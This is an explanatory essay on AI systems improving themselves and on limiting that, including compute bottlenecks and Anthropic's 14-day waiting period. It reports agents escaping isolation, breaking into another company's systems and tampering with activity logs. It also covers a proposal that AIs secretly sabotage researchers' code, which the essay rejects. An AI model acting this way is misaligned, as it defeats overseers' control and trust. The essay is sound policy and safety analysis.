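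A language model with fixed weights can already do something close to this if it keeps a folder of notes, instructions and scripts that it rewrites after each job. Its behaviour may improve a great deal, and checking its weights would not reveal the change.

Omohundro thought that blocking every such route was hopeless, and that developers should instead make sure self-improving systems behave well. But he assumed a system clever enough to defeat its barriers, and did not estimate how clever that is. A materials-science AI that is poor at computer security might never get past its barriers.

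A developer could also restrict the kinds of tools the system may build. For example, a force predictor takes in the positions of atoms and outputs the forces on them, so a simple program can check that a new network does only that. A network that takes in text and outputs text or code would fail the check. But the check would not catch a better training method that the system devised for the force predictor, even though that method might also work on other networks.

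### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether the distinction matters

Beneath the Arbital entry, Christiano writes that he doesn't separate self-modification from AI systems designing AI, because AI researchers already use powerful computational tools and he expects these to improve until human involvement no longer helps. Better tools could leave people with either more or less understanding of the systems they help build.

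Christiano then considers an AI that designs a successor of its own accord, which the AI's makers can't control. In his view, they had already lost control when the AI began doing things they didn't want, and the successor doesn't make that loss worse. He thinks the successor would matter only if progress were so fast that a lapse inside a careful project could create a rival strong enough to endanger it. He also compares doing without AI-designed AI to using inefficient systems and coordinating so that nobody uses better ones. He doesn't expect that to work unless the world comes to see the situation as extraordinarily dire.

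Yudkowsky replies that aligning an AI is harder than making it capable. He thinks the advantage of known algorithms is that, if a developer runs them with only minor variations, the AI's internal representations might stay clear enough for people to monitor what it is thinking. If AI systems redesign important parts of the program, the developer needs inspection methods that keep working through each redesign, and developing those would take a great deal of extra research.

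Christiano's case rests on the claim that if people can control this year's AI systems, using those systems to help design next year's doesn't make next year's much harder to control. He would have to show that existing checks work about as well on AI-designed systems as on human-designed ones, or that AI helps people update the checks in time. He accepts that a computer can test an AI's ability more easily than its alignment, which may need a human judge. He also accepts that a failure in one generation can pass to all later ones, and that keeping the same designs for longer can make control easier. But he thinks these points make the problem somewhat harder without changing its nature.

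Yudkowsky would have to show that AI-made algorithms are harder to understand, and that a developer who does without them can still be the first to reach a pivotal level of ability. The entry says that nobody knows whether a developer can do this, and gives that as one reason MIRI doesn't restrict its attention to such designs.

There is some evidence about how understandable the algorithms are, but it is mixed. The rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres is a short formula that an engineer can read. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. That could have causes other than algorithms being harder to understand, such as greater ability or longer tasks.

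Christiano's remark about having already lost seems too strong for a materials AI. Such a system might train a forbidden network because its instructions were unclear, but otherwise do as it was told. If the developer finds the network the next morning and deletes it, it may do no lasting harm. A ban with good monitoring could limit the harm from small failures like this, even if it would be useless against an AI determined to get around it.

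### An AI's own reasons not to improve itself

In his argument for self-improvement, Omohundro also expects a system to deliberate carefully before changing itself, because a change that subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly from then on by its present standards. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, goes further in a 2024 paper for Lawfare, arguing that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

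Salib starts from the standard argument that a highly capable AI could endanger people. It could have almost any goal, resources and self-protection would help it pursue most goals, and its makers would struggle to give it the goal they intended. He points out that the same argument applies when the maker is another AI, so an AI that builds a more capable successor may be creating a rival. Salib uses words such as "fear" to describe the AI's reasons, but says readers can take them as metaphors because the argument requires only that systems act as if they had such reasons.

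Copying the goal into the successor may not solve the problem, because AI systems often learn a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

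In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paper clips but is a failure by the first system's standards. The first system could copy its reward function, which is ordinary code, but its learned goals lie somewhere in billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret.

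Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. Salib expects recognition to come first, because most people can understand the risk and very few can improve AI. He expects alignment to come last, because an aligned AI is only one of many kinds of capable AI that could be built. If he is right, an AI with roughly human abilities would not improve itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". A separate post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, makes the same basic argument.

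One reply in *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for very rapid self-improvement) is that an AI could examine itself and experiment on copies more easily than people can, so it might manage to build something similar to itself but better. Even if a successor kept only some of the AI's goals, the extra power might be worth the risk. A comment in *truepath's Shortform* adds that an AI with simple goals may find alignment easier, so a misaligned system with simple goals might improve quickly while systems aligned with people hold back.

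Many improvements also pose little threat to an AI's goals. A faster simulation program or a network that predicts forces won't become a rival. Salib accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, though he thinks a very large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. His argument is therefore weakest for helper tools, which a materials AI would be most likely to build.

Even where the argument works, the AI is protecting its own goals, and people benefit only as a side effect. The benefit lasts until the AI learns to align a successor with itself. If people have learned to align AI by then, they can make sure that the improved systems serve human interests. Otherwise, the AI can improve as far as it is able, with goals people may not share.

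The argument also gives no protection against people who order the improvement or carry it out themselves. Salib suggests that AI systems might prevent this by putting bugs in researchers' code or corrupting their data. He presents this as a way AI might save people from themselves, but a developer could hardly call a system safe if it secretly sabotaged research.

An AI can recognise the risk of improving itself only if it understands that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. A developer who builds a minimal materials system by removing its knowledge of AI may remove this understanding too. Salib says that his argument doesn't cover systems without a model of their own goals, and that people using such systems to improve AI is a serious danger.

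*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* proposes that AI systems refuse this work, partly because people seem unlikely to coordinate to stop it. A developer could train a materials AI to refuse, without relying on the AI to work out the risk itself. But the developer, or anyone else with the weights, could later train it to stop refusing.

### What improvement needs besides ability

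An AI that is able to improve itself and has a reason to do so still needs access, computing power and time. The amounts differ greatly between routes, and the times here are rough:

| Route | Access | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes, scripts and ordinary programs | Somewhere to store and run files | Very little | Minutes to days |
| Training a small network as a tool | Training software and data | One chip or more | Hours to days |
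| Running more copies of itself | Its weights, or permission to start new copies | Enough to run each copy | Minutes |
| Training its own weights further | Its weights and training code | Often many chips for a large model | Hours to weeks |
| Training a more capable successor from scratch | Training code and a huge amount of data | Many thousands of chips | Months |

A developer can keep the system's weights on machines it can't read, and can withhold the training code for large models. Withholding computing power is harder, because an AI that does materials science needs chips for its simulations. The developer could allow only approved programs on those chips and compare the hours each job uses with the hours it should need.

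Even a small surplus of computing time would make some AI research possible. An AI experiment takes about 66 chip-hours, so a spare 1,000 chip-hours would allow 15. That might be enough to improve a small network. It wouldn't be enough to train a large successor, but if the system found a better training method using a few chips, someone with more chips could use it.

### Whether limited computing power would stop the loop

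Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would stop a much larger loop, in which an AI company has automated its research and progress comes from better algorithms alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These AI systems would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments.

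Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula such as

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, all set to 1 today. The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is below zero, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and with *K* still at 1 the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Giving the two inputs equal weight is a simplification, but it shows how much depends on ρ:

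| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| Above 0 | No limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an article from the research group Forethought, estimates that if ρ is −0.2, AI progress could speed up by at most about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. That would still allow a year's progress in about 12 days. The article quotes Epoch AI's argument that, if ρ is negative, an acceleration driven by software can last only until computing power runs short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but noted that in many other parts of the economy, inputs can't easily replace each other.

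Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Using their baseline model, they found that the two can, which favours a runaway loop. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, they found the opposite.

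The disagreement between these two results comes down to whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. Chan and colleagues say that if they do, a loop driven by software alone looks impossible, but they call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might learn to do it better.

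Chan and colleagues are more confident that the loop could continue despite the other main obstacle, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if a number called the returns to research effort is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the number stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, but a shortage of computing power might prevent this.

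Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, progress accelerates without more people or chips if

*a* + *c* × *d* > 1

Each letter stands for the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms directly affect the rate of further improvement (*a*), often slowing it because new ideas become harder to find. They also make AI more capable (*d*), and more capable AI finds improvements faster (*c*). A shortage of chips for experiments would weaken the loop by lowering *c*.

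Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop of AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability scale makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9 per cent. Over a ten-point gain, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9 per cent a point, and by about 4 at 15 per cent. They stress that the data and the model are very uncertain, and that the estimate has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

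They also consider a loop that makes AI much better at finding certain algorithms but not at other work. A materials science AI in such a loop might greatly speed up AI research but get little better at materials science.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that a loop could improve efficiency by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reached its limits. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. The range comes from simulations with many different assumed values.

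Two theoretical papers leave the dispute open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour, but its model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. It also finds that companies that share improvements can form such a loop together, even if none of them could alone. A materials company that published its AI system's training methods might contribute to such a loop even if its own system stayed the same.

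Better data could narrow the disagreement. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* says nobody can yet measure what is probably the most important unknown in its model, and there are no historical parallels. For now, a developer can rely on a shortage of chips to stop one materials system from training a large successor, but can't assume the shortage would stop a company whose AI systems do all the research.

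### How well boundaries held in 2026

A limit on computing power works only if the system can't get more elsewhere. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope several times. In one incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its own agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their activity.

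The instructions and the isolation both failed in the incident, and the attempt to tamper with the records could have undermined the monitoring too. Cybersecurity tests require skill at breaking into computers, so an AI built for materials science without that skill might not have escaped. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek to improve themselves, since agents can exceed their limits just to complete a task.

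Even rare lapses can matter in a long project. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found lapses in at most 0.01 per cent of outputs. At that upper limit, a materials project with 100,000 outputs would contain ten. Most would probably have nothing to do with AI research, but the developer would need to be sure that none gave the system its own weights or a large supply of chips.

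## Waiting periods and other limits on a developer's own use

An AI that stays within its limits can still help to improve AI if its developer asks it to. Anthropic blocked outside customers from using a model for frontier AI development, but its own researchers could still use it for that. On 30 November 2026, the company set a limit for them too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. He said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

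The rule limits when Anthropic uses an ability the model already has. It offers much less protection than a model without the ability would, because on the fifteenth day the company can approve the same research using the same weights. A developer of a materials AI could go further and promise never to use its system for AI research, but the protection would still depend on the developer keeping that promise.

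*Today's AI safety posts* (Manton Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's two reasons for thinking that even a short wait helps. The wait stops a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, which is the tightest form of the loop. It also gives people more time to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

### The proposal for a legal waiting period

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait for frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. His other proposed principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with roughly an employee's access, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

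Amodei begins his argument for the wait by saying that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree (quoted in Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and he thinks any company that let it happen would be acting dangerously.

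During a waiting period, a developer may not use its new model for capability research at all. Afterwards, it may use the model as much as it likes. This avoids having to decide how much AI help is too much. A ban on all AI help with AI research would forbid using AI even for routine programming, and a ban on only the extreme case might take effect too late.

Amodei rejects a full stop to powerful AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

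OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day. They want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and the limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. Reece points out that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how far ahead of people it gets.

### How much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research

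Less than four weeks earlier, METR had published the most detailed outside study so far of AI's effect on a developer's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

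Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability scale, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that these models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, but it wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

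METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still led the work, and much of the acceleration came from researchers who used AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

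Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Progress only doubled, so they may have overestimated the benefit, or AI may have sped up work that doesn't determine how fast models improve.

METR's estimate supersedes Anthropic's earlier statement that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. But the estimate doesn't quite establish that AI alone has doubled the pace. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7, or to about 2.4 at the top of the interval.

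METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

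Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

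### What a wait does to a runaway loop

A wait could limit such an acceleration. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after. The times are 180 days, 90 days, 45 days and so on. Their total never exceeds 360 days, so without a wait, any number of generations fits into that period.

Now suppose the developer waits *w* days after finishing each model before starting the next. It finishes generation *n* on day

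360 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + *w* × (*n* − 1)

The first part approaches 360, but the second keeps growing, so the number of generations in any period now has a limit:

| Wait | Generations by day 360 | Generations by day 720 | Most in any later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 3 | 26 | About 26 |
| 60 days | 2 | 7 | About 6 |
| 90 days | 2 | 5 | About 4 |

The last column is a year divided by the wait. Early on, building the models takes most of the time, so the length of the wait makes little difference. Later, when a model takes only hours to build, the wait determines how quickly one model can follow another.

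Reece thinks a 14-day waiting period would effectively limit the recursive part of the process. In the example, it does limit the number of generations, which would otherwise be unlimited. But people would eventually have to understand a new generation every two weeks, and they would probably learn little about each one before it started work on the next.

### The previous model keeps working

The example assumes that all research stops during the wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers can continue with the previous model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In *w* days, the old model then does work that would take the new one *w*/*s* days, so the wait costs only

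*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of the new model's work. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a 60-day wait costs 10 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the wait costs 30 days, and if ten times as fast, 54 days. A waiting period is therefore cheap while models improve gradually, and costs more when each one is a large advance.

New models may appear more often than every 14 days, but each has to wait 14 days before it can help to build another, so a chain in which each model helps to build the next can still grow by at most about 26 links a year.

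Two forecasts estimate the delay with a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. It models how progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland gives median delays to two earlier milestones:

| Wait | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
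|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The forecasts rely on the same simulation, so their rough agreement isn't independent support. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

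Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If people lose control after six more generations of AI, a 14-day wait for each generation delays this by 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because he assumes that no progress occurs during the waits.

Lifland still thinks the 14-day rule is worthwhile, partly as practice, but would prefer a longer period. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. That would allow about four links in three years.

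Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's simulation, this delays AI progress by only two or three days, because other research continues while the training run waits. He thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. He would rather limit the computing power companies can spend on AI research, which would slow work with both old and new models.

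### Safety research, science and capability research

The exemption for safety work is necessary because one purpose of the wait is to give researchers time to study the new model. But a lot of safety research also makes models more capable. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so that AI would do what people want. It also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

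The same could happen during a 14-day wait. A safety team might use the new model to write difficult AI research tasks for measuring how dangerous the model is. If a computer can score the tasks, another team could use them to train the next model. The safety team might also find a way to make the model report when an experiment is too weak to support its conclusion. This would make the model more honest, and also better at research.

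The words "aimed at" make the rule depend on the purpose of the research. A rule based on effect would stop many of the studies that the wait is meant to allow time for. As a compromise, a developer could let its safety team do these studies but withhold the results from capability researchers until the wait ends. That would be easy for a report or a set of tasks, but harder for an idea that comes up in conversation.

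Scientific projects raise the same problem, because a better training method developed for a model that predicts forces might also work on language models. Anthropic's rule appears to allow such a project if its goal is to develop a battery. To catch these cases, the developer would have to examine what a project produces as well as its purpose.

METR found that AI mainly assists people, which makes the line harder to enforce because small requests from staff, like those from customers, may not show which project they are for. Anthropic could deny whole capability teams the new model for 14 days, which would be simpler than judging each request. However, someone on an exempt team could still use the model to answer a question from a colleague on a capability team.

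### When the clock starts and who checks it

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. If a waiting period starts only when training ends, a developer might be able to use a nearly finished checkpoint for research before the period begins. To prevent this, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights, and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

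Under this proposal, the developer may keep training the checkpoint's own weights during the wait. Blocking that too would encourage developers to test fewer checkpoints, and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, so a developer couldn't avoid it by dividing a large advance into many small ones.

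The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would begin the waiting period only when the developer releases the model to the public. As AdamYedidia (2026) summarises his argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, releasing a powerful model is risky because users may get around its safeguards, but using it to build a stronger one is riskier. A developer that doesn't trust a model enough to release it therefore shouldn't use it to build a stronger one. Patel also worries that companies will otherwise keep their best models for internal research.

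AdamYedidia supports the change but doubts that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. If a developer never released its materials AI, Patel's waiting period would never start, so the developer could never use the system to improve AI.

A hash identifies the weights but doesn't reveal what the developer does with them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that outsiders can't check whether it waits. The writer compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents. One of those agents twice disobeyed a rule written in capital letters.

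Embedded evaluators are the best available answer to this objection because they could read internal records and question staff. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR's study suggests that evaluators with good access can correct a company's public account, but that the company may prevent them from publishing the evidence.

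### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that waits while its competitors do not may lose its lead to a less careful company. Amodei proposes requiring the same wait of every frontier developer in the United States. Häggström objects that Anthropic shouldn't make the longer wait depend on what its competitors do, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

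The law may not pass soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may oppose it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go further than a delay and ban superintelligent AI.

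An American law would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on AI-automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

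Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, which fits that conclusion. The comparison is rough, because ChinaTalk estimates today's gap rather than a delay to superintelligence. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one.

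A company that only sells materials would lose less by waiting, because it doesn't compete to build the most capable AI. It could rule out AI research for as long as it uses its system, though it would occasionally have to give up a faster simulation or a better force predictor. A rival that allowed such tools might find a better battery first, so even this company would have some reason to relax its rule.
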